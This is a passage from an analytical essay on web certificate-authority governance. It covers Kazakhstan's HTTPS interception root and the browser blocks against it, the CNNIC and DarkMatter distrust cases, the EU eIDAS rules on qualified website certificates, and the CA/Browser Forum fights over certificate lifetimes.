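The operators said the certificate would protect customers from fraud, hacking and illegal content. Sundara Raman and colleagues inferred from the choice of email and social media sites as targets that the real purpose was surveillance. They saw no altered pages but could not rule out selective changes. A participant in the Bugzilla discussion passed on reports that some Facebook pages showed a block notice to people who had installed the root. The government may have wanted to censor individual pages as well as read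 messages, since a filter that cannot decrypt traffic can only block a whole site or none of it.

The system also exposed people to other attackers. Until 19 July, its false certificates used 1,024-bit keys, which the researchers thought many other governments could probably break.

The equipment ran intermittently and stopped on 7 August. The government called the test a success and said it would use the certificate again if cyberattacks threatened national security.

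### Blocking a root that users had installed

Google and Mozilla blocked the Qaznet root on 21 August 2019, and Apple blocked it in Safari. Mozilla told users that Firefox would treat the root as invalid even if they had installed it themselves.

Refusing to list a CA only sets a default, since users can still install the root themselves and browsers normally accept that choice. Companies rely on this to inspect traffic on their own computers, and so do some antivirus programs. In this case, the vendors overrode the device's owner and made it impossible to follow an official instruction in their browsers.

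Their best justification is that few people in Kazakhstan had made a free or informed choice to install the root certificate. The operators presented it as a security measure and didn't explain that it allowed interception. Anyone who refused it lost access to Google and Facebook. CPJ, a press-freedom group, had documented the government jailing journalists, so some users risked prison as well as their privacy.

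*MITM on all HTTPS traffic in Kazakhstan*, a Bugzilla report by u643384, asked Mozilla to block the root and drew several objections. One participant asked why browser vendors should intervene in a sovereign country's affairs. He also saw no difference in principle between the government and the companies that decrypt traffic on behalf of websites. Tom Ritter replied that a website chooses to share its data with such a company. His reply answers the comparison with websites' contractors, but not the one with employers who inspect their staff's traffic. Employers differ from the government for another reason, which is that they own the computers they monitor and an employee can use her own phone for private messages, while someone whose whole country's traffic is intercepted has no such alternative.

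Others wanted a stronger warning, such as one that made the user type a sentence acknowledging that the certificate's owner could see everything. A Kazakh participant thought many people, especially the elderly, would ignore such a warning.

The practical objection was that a block might not work. Kai Engert argued on Mozilla's list in 2016 that people who needed the internet would switch to software that accepted the root. One participant in 2019 expected the government to impose its own browser, though others thought the attempt would fail.

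Blocking a government's root certificate in browsers puts pressure on the government because installing the root no longer gives people access to the intercepted sites. Before the block, only people who refused the root lost access. If the interception resumed afterward, everyone using a major browser would lose access, so the government would have to leave the traffic alone or cut most of the population off from Google. This works only if the main vendors act together, because otherwise people can change browsers. The events of 2019 did not test whether it works, because the interception had stopped two weeks before the block.

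### New roots after each block

Kazakhstan's government tried again to intercept HTTPS traffic on 6 December 2020, in the capital, Nur-Sultan. The authorities called it a "cybersecurity exercise", according to Slashdot's *Kazakhstan's Government Begins Intercepting HTTPS Traffic In Its Capital* (2020), which quotes ZDNet. Operators redirected customers to instructions for installing a new root certificate, named Information Security Certification Authority. Sundara Raman (2021) found that the interception covered the same domains as before on a slightly larger scale and was active only on that day.

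Mozilla (2020) called this a "troubling rehash" of 2019 and said it contradicted the Mozilla Manifesto, which describes individuals' security and privacy online as fundamental. Later that month, Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft blocked the new root.

Kazakhstan then generated a replacement. In *Add another regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL*, Wilson asked colleagues to block a later version that the government's test site had begun to use. In *Add New Kazakhstan Root Certificate to OneCRL*, a user called theuser reported a false certificate for an entertainment site. Mozilla recorded the resulting block as "Kazakhstan MITM (#10)".

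The interception continued into 2024. OONI's *Kazakhstan* draws on tests that volunteers ran for the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). Between 2021 and 2024, these tests detected seven intermediate certificates under four root certificates, used to intercept traffic to at least 14 domains on at least 19 networks. The 2019 count was 37 domains, but OONI tests a different and much shorter list of sites, so the lower figure does not prove that the interception shrank.

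OONI also found that the operators had kept using intermediate certificates after they expired, one of them for almost two years. During that time, even a person who had installed the root would have seen an error, so the equipment could stop people from visiting a site but could not read their traffic. OONI suspected that someone had forgotten to renew the certificates. The vendors' blocks had much the same effect for anyone with an up-to-date browser. The government could still intercept connections, but the blocks made it harder to do so without people noticing.

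### CNNIC, admitted despite protests and later removed

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, joined Mozilla's list in 2009. In early 2010, users objected, alleging that the Chinese government controlled it. Freedom to Tinker pointed out that the other major browsers had already admitted CNNIC. One of its readers asked why China should face restrictions when everybody else could issue "whatever certificates they want". Mozilla kept CNNIC because the objectors feared what it might do but had not shown that it had broken a rule.

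In March 2015, Google discovered unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. They came from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company to which CNNIC had issued an intermediate certificate. CNNIC explained that MCS had agreed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. Instead, MCS had put the private key in a device that intercepted traffic on the company's own network. Google found no sign that anyone had used the certificates elsewhere.

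Google still held CNNIC responsible for giving such power to an organisation unfit to hold it. On 1 April, Google announced that Chrome would remove CNNIC's roots but accept existing certificates for a limited time. Mozilla rejected certificates issued on or after that date. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) cites an Ars Technica headline that gives the reason as a "breach of trust". CNNIC called Google's decision unacceptable. Both vendors allowed CNNIC to reapply.

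The protesters of 2010 were right that CNNIC was a risk, but they had warned of Chinese state surveillance. CNNIC instead failed by relying on a customer's promise when it could have set a technical limit. Microsoft relies on a similar promise when it limits governments by contract.

### DarkMatter, refused because of its other business

DarkMatter, a security company in Abu Dhabi, applied to join Mozilla's list in 2017. It already issued trusted certificates through intermediates signed by another CA, QuoVadis. In January 2019, Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had hacked dissidents and journalists for the United Arab Emirates, and that DarkMatter had taken over the operation. DarkMatter denied the allegations.

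Nobody showed that DarkMatter had issued a false certificate, but participants in the public discussion found that its serial numbers contained 63 random bits instead of the required 64. Apple, Google and GoDaddy had made the same error on a far larger scale, so the error could hardly justify singling out DarkMatter.

In July 2019, Mozilla refused DarkMatter's application and blocked the company's existing intermediates. Purushothaman and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report that Mozilla saw a "significant risk" to users. A company that hacks people's devices for a government has a clear motive to misuse a CA, and the misuse might not be discovered in time. But Mozilla had to rely on journalists' anonymous sources for the central charge, which DarkMatter could not easily disprove. DarkMatter's position was weaker than CNNIC's in 2010 because the reports concerned its own work, while the complaint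 against CNNIC was mainly about its government.

### Russia builds around the vendors

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions and the departure of foreign CAs left some Russian sites unable to renew their certificates. In March, the Ministry of Digital Development began issuing free replacements under its own root certificate. None of the four major programs trusted this root, so the government told people to install it by hand or use a Russian browser that accepted it, such as Yandex's. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, began moving its sites to the new certificates that autumn.

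In the 2019 discussion of Kazakhstan, one participant dismissed the idea of a national browser by citing Sputnik, a failed Russian one. Another predicted that companies might add Russian roots to win the Russian market. The second was more accurate, because Yandex already had a popular browser and the government didn't need to create one.

Yandex said its browser would accept the root only for sites on a published list, which would prevent its use to impersonate Gmail there. This protection depends on Yandex enforcing the list, and Yandex is subject to Russian law. Someone who manually installs the root in another browser doesn't have this protection.

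Purushothaman and colleagues argue that government roots are "hardly justifiable" and that a government should get certificates from a trusted CA like any other organisation. The Russian case shows a risk in that advice, since a foreign CA may stop serving a country for reasons unrelated to its websites' security. That risk doesn't mean browsers should have trusted the Russian state to issue certificates for any site in the world.

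### Do the vendors judge conduct or countries?

| Authority | What the vendors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, United States, 2012 | It admitted selling a company an intermediate for inspecting staff traffic | Mozilla kept it and told all CAs to end the practice |
| French government, 2013 | An authority under its root had issued certificates for Google's domains to inspect traffic | Google and Mozilla limited the root to French domains |
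| CNNIC, China, 2015 | A customer had issued certificates for Google's domains in a traffic-inspection device | Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates |
| Kazakhstan, 2019 | The government had intercepted traffic on a national scale | Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the root even where users had installed it |
| DarkMatter, United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Press reports linked it to hacking for the government | Mozilla refused it and blocked its intermediates |
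| Russian government, 2022 | Sanctions had cut sites off from foreign CAs; nobody had shown interception | The vendors did not list the root, but users could install it |

Kazakhstan and Russia provide the best evidence that a certificate authority's conduct affects how browser vendors treat it. Both governments asked citizens to install a national root certificate, and both have poor records on internet freedom. The vendors overrode users' choices only in Kazakhstan, where researchers had measured interception of web traffic.

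In the Trustwave, French and CNNIC cases, somebody used an intermediate certificate to inspect traffic on a private network, but only CNNIC, the Chinese CA, was removed from the root programs. Critics who think the vendors treat American and allied organisations more gently have a reasonable case. Trustwave, unlike CNNIC in 2015, could say in its defence that it had disclosed its own mistake and that Mozilla had not yet clearly told CAs the practice was forbidden.

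France had no such excuse in 2013 either. CNNIC ran the .cn registry, so limiting it to .cn would have been an obvious equivalent to France's domain limit. Such a limit arguably suited France better, since a government needs certificates only for its own sites and CNNIC had commercial customers. The difference in treatment may reflect CNNIC's carelessness in giving an outside company unlimited power to issue certificates, but it remains the strongest support for the charge of bias.

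The DarkMatter decision also has an awkward American parallel. Francisco Partners, an American investment firm, bought Comodo's certificate business in 2017, while it owned a majority of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Comodo stayed on the lists. One could argue that sharing an owner with a spyware company is less serious than running hacking operations, and Francisco Partners sold its NSO stake in early 2019. But Mozilla later treated shared investors as a serious concern when it questioned TrustCor.

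Other evidence weighs against the idea that the vendors simply favor Americans. They removed Symantec, one of the largest American CAs, and TrustCor's suspected links were to an American surveillance contractor. Purushothaman and colleagues found that only Microsoft's list included the American government's roots, while every list included Hong Kong's and Turkey's. But an American agency might not need its own root if it could compel an American CA to sign for it. Purushothaman and colleagues concede that governments can coerce private CAs, but think this is harder because such companies depend on audits and their reputation. Certificate Transparency also makes a secretly ordered certificate harder to hide.

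Mozilla's written criteria now count low internet freedom scores and high perceived corruption in an applicant's country against the applicant. This is more honest than pretending that only technical conduct matters, and the scores come from outside organisations. But a well-run CA in a low-scoring country cannot change its government's score, and can only offer more evidence about itself than a similar company elsewhere would need.

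## The European Union's attempt to bind browsers by law

Kazakhstan pressed its citizens to install a government root, while the European Union put the obligation on browser vendors. Since 2024, EU law has required vendors to recognise certificates from issuers that European governments supervise, and to show users the legal identity in each certificate. Critics feared that governments could put CAs into browsers and keep them there. Whether governments can do so depends more on a technical standard published in 2025 than on the law's main articles.

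### What a qualified certificate adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, created qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs). As amended, it defines a website certificate as one that links the site to "the natural or legal person to whom the certificate is issued". Unlike a domain-validated certificate, a QWAC names the company behind the site.

Extended-validation certificates do this too, and Mozilla calls a QWAC "essentially an EV certificate (EU's version)" in a comment in Firefox's source code. The larger difference is that browser vendors approve ordinary CAs, while a QWAC issuer answers to a supervisory body appointed by its member state. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that an accredited assessor audits each issuer at least every 24 months, and that each state publishes a trusted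 list of the issuers it has approved. The root programs' annual audits are more frequent.

No website has to buy a QWAC, and few did. Most buyers were financial firms that needed one under EU payment rules, often for connections that didn't involve a browser. Visitors to a website would hardly have noticed a QWAC. By 2020 the major browsers had all removed the green address bar and similar displays for extended validation, after studies suggested that they did little for users, though some people dispute those findings. In *Looks like a duck, swims like a duck, QWACs like a duck*, Helme likewise objects that QWACs help only if users notice the name and act on it.

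### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The original Article 45 of the European Union regulation specified what a qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC) must contain and placed no duty on browsers. The Commission spent years discussing the matter with browser vendors. One idea from those talks was to deliver the qualified identity in a different kind of certificate, called an attribute certificate. CCADB's *Qualified Website Authentication Certificates Interoperability* (2020) collects objections to this idea from Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Vivaldi.

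On 3 June 2021 the Commission proposed to make recognition and display compulsory for browsers. The dispute peaked in autumn 2023, when a draft leaked from the closed negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission. Critics thought it widened the browsers' duties and weakened the safeguards. More than 500 scientists and several campaign groups signed an open letter against it, and Mozilla staged a protest in Brussels. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the text ambiguous. OpenSSF's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023) explained why the open-source security foundation had joined other organisations in backing Mozilla.

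The negotiators reached agreement on 8 November 2023 and kept the provisions that worried the critics most. The version in inza.blog's *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation* (2023) already contains the ban on extra requirements in the words that became law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), dated 11 April 2024, wrote the new duties into eIDAS:

- Browser vendors must recognise and support QWACs that meet the EU's requirements.
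- They must display the identity data "in a user-friendly manner".
- QWACs may not face "any mandatory requirements" other than the EU's own.
- A small company is exempt from the duty to support QWACs for its first five years as a browser provider.

Article 45a forbids vendors to take measures that conflict with these duties, then makes an exception for emergencies. Suppose Mozilla learned that an attacker had stolen a QWAC issuer's private key:

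1. Mozilla could stop recognising the affected certificates at once, without asking permission. It would need "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity, and it would have to identify the certificates.
2. It would then write to the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificates' owners to explain its concerns and what it had done.
3. The supervisor would investigate.
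4. If the supervisor left the certificates' qualified status in place, it would ask Mozilla to end the measures.

This exception would cover emergencies like DigiNotar and eMudhra. It fits the TrustCor and Entrust cases poorly, because nobody had found a dangerous certificate in either. Article 45a also sets no deadline for the investigation, and the supervisor who decides may belong to the government that approved the issuer.

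### The argument for public control

The Commission and European issuers were arguing more about power than about cryptography. Mueller compares a root authority to a sovereign because each decides who belongs to an order that everyone under it relies on. Four American organisations, none elected by Europeans, held this power over the websites of European banks, courts and tax offices. They could refuse a European CA without giving reasons or allowing an outside appeal. Under eIDAS, an elected parliament and national governments set the criteria, and public bodies apply them.

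Supporters also pointed out that vendors could have recognised QWACs voluntarily since 2014 but had not. They argued that if a legislature decides that citizens should be able to see who runs a website, a foreign software company should not be able to overrule it by declining to display the name.

Some supporters of this argument had a commercial interest in it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Dikshit and colleagues list among the supporters a trade association of qualified issuers, the German state printer (whose subsidiary D-Trust sells certificates), and Entrust, which complained that browser vendors had no lawful basis for their root store decisions.

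However, the argument does not extend beyond Europe. Vendors normally ship the same root store worldwide, so a CA imposed by European law could endanger people in Brazil, who have no vote in Europe. Even Europeans would have only partial control. A Spanish user would depend on the supervisors of all 27 member states, since any of them could approve an issuer that browsers had to recognise.

### The argument against compulsory trust

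The researchers argued that, under the flat model, requiring vendors to accept QWACs for encrypted connections would let each member state approve a CA capable of impersonating every site on the web. A vendor that discovered a problem could block certificates temporarily, but the government's own supervisor could then tell it to stop blocking them. The ban on extra requirements might even have prevented browsers from requiring Certificate Transparency. The researchers also expected less democratic governments to copy the law.

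Supporters called this fear absurd. They said that browsers would recognise QWACs only to display a name, and that nobody had shown that a government had used one for surveillance. They argued that a state that wanted to try would need a corrupt issuer whose auditor and supervisor both ignored the misconduct, and that it could spy on people more cheaply by other means.

The first of these replies was technically wrong at the time, because a QWAC on a website was an ordinary certificate with a legal identity added. A browser could not trust the name in it without also trusting the key that protected the connection. The clean record since 2014 was weak evidence, because throughout that period browsers could reject any issuer they distrusted. Official supervision was no guarantee either, since DigiNotar had issued qualified certificates and an authority under the French state's root had produced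 certificates for Google's domains.

The negotiators answered the critics with a recital stating that vendors remain free to protect web traffic in the way they consider best. A recital is an introductory passage that explains a law but does not have the force of its articles. The researchers welcomed the statement but doubted that it would prevail over the prohibition, which was in the articles. On the wording alone, they had the better argument, and the EU's Court of Justice had recently held in a data-protection case that recitals cannot narrow rights granted by the articles.

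Dikshit and colleagues reduced the controversy to 20 arguments, nine for the law and eleven against, and concluded that many of them depended on how the EU would implement it. They interviewed 15 experts, but nobody from a browser vendor or the Commission agreed to take part.

### Separating the name from the encryption

In February 2025, the European standards body ETSI published *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)*, which sets out two ways to use a qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC) on a website.

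In the first, called 1-QWAC, one certificate both secures the connection and names the owner. Its issuer must be on the EU's trusted list and also satisfy the browser vendor's own root policy.

In the second, called 2-QWAC, the website has two certificates. It gets an ordinary one from any CA that the browser trusts, and a QWAC that browsers will not accept for encryption. The website uses the QWAC's private key to sign a small file, the binding, which contains hashes of its ordinary certificates. When a customer visits a bank that has done this, the browser goes through these steps:

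1. It checks the bank's ordinary certificate under the vendor's own rules and sets up the encrypted connection. If the check fails, the procedure ends here.
2. It finds a link to the binding in the server's reply and downloads the file.
3. It checks that the QWAC leads back to an issuer on the EU's trusted list, has not expired and contains the bank's domain name.
4. It verifies the signature on the binding and confirms that the file lists the certificate from the first step.
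5. It displays the bank's legal name, with the EU's trust mark if that is technically feasible.

If a government forced a qualified issuer to make a false QWAC for the bank, it still couldn't read the customer's traffic, because it would also need an ordinary certificate for the bank's domain from a CA that the vendor trusts. A false 1-QWAC wouldn't let the government read the traffic either unless it passed the vendor's checks, which can include Certificate Transparency. ETSI recommends only that vendors publish any extra requirements for 1-QWACs and show how they benefit users.

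A corrupt or careless issuer could still put a false company name on a fraudster's own website. The policy for 2-QWACs increases this risk by allowing identity checks that, as Dikshit and colleagues note, can be considered weaker than those for an organisation-validated certificate. Users see the same trust mark in either arrangement.

Website owners bear most of the inconvenience. *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* (Ristić, 2025) points out that they must obtain two certificates and sign a new binding whenever the ordinary certificate changes, and that hosting companies will have to rebuild their systems to do this for customers. ETSI did not explain why it offered two arrangements. Ristić suspects that many qualified issuers do not want to become public CAs, and that the root programs are even less keen for them to do so.

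### The position at the end of 2026

The law gave the Commission until 21 May 2025 to adopt detailed rules, but the Commission adopted them almost seven months late, on 16 December 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* makes the ETSI standard the official reference for QWACs in browsers. It applies from 6 January 2027, to give auditors a year to check the issuers. It repeats, again in a recital, that vendors may secure web traffic as they think best. QWACs used outside browsers, including those for payment services, follow other standards.

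Mozilla, the law's most prominent opponent, was ready before that date. Firefox gained the code to verify 2-QWACs in version 146, according to Mozilla's *extend 1-QWAC API to also be able to verify 2-QWAC certificate chains*. Mozilla's *enable QWACs by default on desktop* records that version 153 switched the feature on, but the change did not affect Firefox for Android. In July 2026, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) described Firefox as prepared for "upcoming eIDAS requirements". Under the 2-QWAC arrangement, Mozilla could comply without adding any CAs to its root store.

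Chromium, the open-source project on which Google bases Chrome and Microsoft bases Edge, contains code that downloads a website's binding. Debian's *qwac.cc* includes Chromium's test for 1-QWACs. This code does not establish what users of either browser see. Apple has the same legal duty for Safari.

### What the vendors can still veto

| Decision | Before the 2024 law | Under the law and the ETSI standard |
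|---|---|---|
| Which CAs may secure a connection | The vendor | The vendor |
| Which issuers may vouch for a qualified identity | The vendor could ignore the EU's list | National supervisors, through the EU's trusted lists |
| Whether users see that identity | The vendor | The vendor must display it |
| Whether to suspend a suspect QWAC | The vendor | The vendor at first, then the supervisor |

Vendors have therefore kept the veto that matters most for security but lost one over what their browsers display. Their legal position is weaker than the table suggests, because Article 45 still bans extra requirements, while the vendors' freedom to set them rests on recitals and on a standard that the Commission can replace.

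A dispute over a 1-QWAC could test this. If Google rejected one because its issuer had broken Chrome's rules, the issuer might argue in court that Google was refusing to recognise a qualified certificate. Google could answer that the website was free to keep its qualified identity and get its encryption from another CA. The 2-QWAC makes that a much stronger defence than vendors had in 2023.

The compromise does little for a European CA that wants to sell ordinary certificates. If a root program refuses or removes the CA, being supervised in the EU will not get it onto that program's list.

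## Certificate lifetimes and rule-making by the root programs

In September 2019, CAs in the CA/Browser Forum voted down a proposal to limit certificate lifetimes to 398 days. A year later they were following that limit, because Apple had announced that its devices would reject new certificates that lasted longer. The dispute shows that a single browser vendor can impose a rule even after the Forum has rejected it.

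### Why the expiry date matters

A certificate records what a CA checked on a particular day. If a thief later copies the website's private key, the certificate keeps working for the thief until it expires or browsers learn that the CA has revoked it. The same is true for the previous owner of a domain after it is sold. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) points out that when a company buys a used domain, a previous owner who still holds a valid certificate for it can impersonate the new site.

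Revocation is supposed to deal with such cases, but CAs often revoke late, and many applications never check. Expiry needs no action from the CA, since the browser only has to compare the certificate's end date with its clock.

Long lifetimes also slow the retirement of weak cryptography. Mozilla says browsers needed five years to phase out certificates signed with the hash function MD5, and three for SHA-1, because certificates lasted that long. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) set a much shorter deadline. From 15 March 2027, Chrome is to reject any certificate that depends on a CA key on the P-256 curve, a smaller curve from the same family as the one eMudhra used. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculates that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such a key. Nearly all of them will expire before the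 deadline, so most sites will switch at an ordinary renewal.

The drawback of shorter lifetimes is that site owners must replace certificates more often, and if they forget, visitors see a warning. Such failures were common even when certificates lasted 398 days. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* cites a 2025 report by the security company CyberArk in which 72% of organisations had suffered at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year. Software can replace certificates automatically through ACME, the standard protocol for doing so, but Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty Seven Days* described support for it as poor.

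### How the Forum votes

The Forum counts the votes of CAs and browser vendors separately. A ballot passes if at least two-thirds of the CAs' votes and more than half of the browser vendors' votes are in favour, with at least one yes vote from each group. Abstentions count only towards the quorum, which is more than half the number of members that have recently been attending meetings.

Either side can therefore block the other. All 24 CAs that voted on Ballot 194 were in favour, but the result depended on whether Microsoft's vote was valid. According to The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Voting*, a Microsoft employee had sent it from an address that the mailing list rejected. Without it, only one browser vendor would have been in favour, and the ballot would have failed.

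Few browser vendors usually vote on CA/Browser Forum ballots. Grindal, Srivastava and Mueller (2023), in *WebPKI and Non-Governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, found that an average of 16.6 CAs and 3.3 browser vendors voted per ballot. *Ballot SC102* (CA/Browser Forum, 2026) passed in July 2026 with 19 CAs in favour, and Apple and Mozilla were the only browser vendors to vote.

### The limit that lost in 2019

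The first Baseline Requirements allowed certificates to last 60 months, and this was later cut to 39. An attempt to reduce it to about one year failed in early 2017. The members settled on 825 days in March 2017, as Helme recounts in *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*.

In 2019 Google's Ryan Sleevi proposed limiting certificate lifetimes to 398 days, with support from Apple and Let's Encrypt. He argued that a CA could reuse its checks on an applicant for 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could persist for four and a half years. All seven browser vendors that voted supported the proposal, but CAs voted 20 to 11 against it.

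The CAs cited their customers' opposition. The SSL Store reports that three CAs had surveyed about 4,000 customers and found that 83% opposed the change. The CAs had an interest in that result, but it is reasonable evidence that website owners expected the change to be a nuisance. Nobody had surveyed the people who visit those sites, and the result is not evidence about the risk to them.

Five months later, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Apple's Clint Wilson announced that Apple would enforce the limit through its own root program for certificates issued from 1 September 2020. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record that Google supported the plan but did not yet commit itself.

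CAs were unsure what would happen to one that issued a certificate valid for longer than Apple's new limit, and even people at the meeting where Apple announced the limit misunderstood the consequences. Dean Coclin of DigiCert, who answered the Forum's public enquiries, drafted a reply saying that the certificate would fail on Apple devices but the CA would face no penalty. After other members corrected him, he explained in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* (Coclin, 2020) that Apple would treat issuing such a certificate as a policy violation that could lead to distrust, although the Baseline Requirements still allowed 825 days. Apple's slides and support article did not mention this penalty, and in May Santoni asked Apple to put it in writing in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Santoni, 2020).

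The other vendors followed within months:

- **22 June 2020:** Google's *Certificate Lifetimes* announced the same limit from Chrome 85 and called any violation a critical security failure by the CA.
- **9 July:** Mozilla said it intended to adopt the limit. It had surveyed every CA on its list, and all of them already planned to comply by September.
- **16 July:** The Forum passed CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020), which wrote the limit into the Baseline Requirements along with several other root program rules.

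Seven of the 15 CAs that voted yes in July 2020 had voted no to the same 398-day limit in September 2019: Certum, GDCA, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, SwissSign, TWCA and TrustCor. The 2020 ballot covered many rules at once, so a CA could vote yes without supporting the limit. The Greek CA HARICA voted yes but described the ballot as "overloaded" and the limit as controversial. It also said it remained committed to making rules by industry consensus (Zacharopoulos, 2020, *VOTING BEGINS*).

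### From 398 days to 47

Apple also proposed the next reduction, this time by ballot, and Google, Mozilla and Sectigo endorsed it. Voting closed on 11 April 2025, and the new schedule entered the Baseline Requirements on 16 May, according to Zacharopoulos's *Results of Review Period* (2025).

| Ballot | Limit | CAs: yes, no, abstain | Browser vendors: yes, no, abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
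| SC22, September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| SC31, July 2020 | 398 days, with other rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| SC081v3, April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

At least six CAs that had opposed a 398-day limit in 2019 later voted for a 47-day limit. They may have changed their minds as automation spread or decided that opposition was pointless, and the vote totals are consistent with both explanations.

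Feisty Duck explains the odd number as one month plus some time to fix problems. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates of the three steps, which determine the workload for an organisation with 1,000 certificates:

| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year | Renewals per working day | Average days a stolen key stays usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days | 917 | 4 | 199 |
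| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1,825 | 7 | 100 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3,650 | 15 | 50 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7,766 | 31 | 23.5 |

The number of renewals a year is 1,000 × 365 ÷ the lifetime in days. This assumes that every certificate has the maximum lifetime, that the organisation renews it on the day it expires, and that a year has 250 working days. A careful organisation renews earlier, and if it replaced its 47-day certificates monthly, it would handle 12,000 renewals a year. The last column assumes that each renewal comes with a new key, that a theft is equally likely on any day, and that revocation fails.

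For someone who renews certificates by hand, each cut in lifetime adds more work and reduces exposure by less than the one before. For 1,000 certificates, the cut from 398 to 200 days shortens average exposure by 99 days and adds 908 renewals a year. The cut from 100 to 47 days shortens it by about 27 days and adds 4,116 renewals a year. The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained, calling that last step "too drastic", according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. It feared that some sites would fail to automate and go back to unencrypted connections, because browsers show a milder warning for those than for an expired certificate.

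In answer to TWCA, almost nobody should be renewing certificates by hand in 2029, and a script that can renew 917 certificates can renew 7,766. From March 2029, a CA may also rely on a check of who controls a domain for only ten days, so nearly every renewal will need a new one. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), Apple described better automation as a side benefit of the change. Given these numbers, it looks more like a precondition, and TWCA's worry about sites that can't automate is fair.

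### The first reduction in practice

The 200-day limit took effect on 15 March 2026. The CA SSL.com switched to 198-day certificates four days earlier, according to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. Existing certificates kept their expiry dates, so the change broke nothing.

The first real test came in late September, when the shorter certificates began to expire. In TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*, Sectigo's chief compliance officer predicted "major internet instability" around 1 October. Nobody seems to have published a count of that autumn's outages. A breakdown on the predicted scale would have been hard to miss, which counts against the forecast, but brief outages on small businesses' sites would not have made the news.

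Much of the evidence about outages also comes from companies that sell a remedy. Sectigo and DigiCert both sell certificate-management software, and *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a DigiCert study. Any later count of outages would have to be compared with the many that organisations already had under the old limit.

The change has not yet affected some organisations. A 398-day certificate issued on 14 March 2026 lasts until 16 April 2027, and its owner will go straight to a 100-day certificate without using a 200-day one.

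### Certificates that also identify clients

Google has since changed what certificates may be used for, again through its own policy. When a customer visits a bank's website, normally only the bank's server presents a certificate. Some systems also require one from the client, the machine making the connection, for example when one company's server contacts another's. Every certificate lists its permitted uses, and many public website certificates covered both server and client use.

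In February 2025, Google decided that Chrome would trust only CA hierarchies dedicated to identifying servers. The policy text quoted in Let's Encrypt's *Chrome Root Program v1.6 and Client Certificates* required that, from 15 June 2026, new certificates no longer be usable for identifying clients. In May 2025, DigiCert (2025) noted that only Chrome had such a rule. Mozilla had hinted that it might follow, and Microsoft had announced nothing. Software that did not need Chrome's trust could, in theory, ignore the change.

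In practice, CAs changed their certificates for everyone. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) gave Chrome's requirements as the reason for removing the client role and suggested private CAs for many of the affected uses. DigiCert will remove the role from all its public website certificates on 1 March 2027, including the qualified certificates that European payment firms use outside browsers. A CA could presumably keep a separate hierarchy for such customers, but it would have to run and audit two systems instead of one.

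In early 2026 Google extended the deadline for website certificates to 15 March 2027, but new intermediates still had to comply from June 2026, according to Encryption Consulting. On the podcast Root Causes (2026), one host said that a Chrome requirement has "the same power" as a Forum rule, since all CAs end up complying.

### What the vote is worth

Grindal and colleagues count 192 ballots between 2013 and 2022, of which 174 had a quorum and 156 passed. They also tabulate how the two sides voted, though this table adds up to only 186:

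| | Most CAs in favour | Most CAs opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser vendors in favour | 156 | 4 |
| Browser vendors opposed | 11 | 15 |

The two sides disagreed on 15 ballots, or 8%, which Grindal and colleagues see as a sign that the two sides' interests converge. But a CA has little reason to vote against a rule it expects a vendor to impose anyway, and the seven CAs that switched in 2020 may have reasoned this way. A proposal from the CAs fails if the vendors reject it, whereas any large vendor can put a proposal the CAs have rejected in its own root policy, as happened with the 398-day limit. Mandatory logging was also imposed through root policy, without any vote.

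Grindal and colleagues also claim that browser vendors "cannot unilaterally dictate the practices of CAs but must negotiate standards with them." The events of 2020 refute this claim if it means that vendors need the CAs' consent, and Grindal and colleagues concede that those events revealed a "power imbalance". The claim depends on users abandoning a browser that blocks too many sites. Apple ran little risk of that, because its limit applied only to certificates that CAs had not yet issued. The CAs complied, and Apple's customers saw few if any warnings.

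The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Vendors negotiate over timing, as shown by the four-year schedule for cutting maximum certificate lifetimes to 47 days and by Google's nine-month postponement. They also have a reason to want a ballot afterwards, because it combines several private policies into one text that auditors can test. When Sleevi proposed the 2020 ballot, he explained that auditors did not normally check rules that existed only in a root program's policy, and that CAs had to work out for themselves which vendor's version was strictest.

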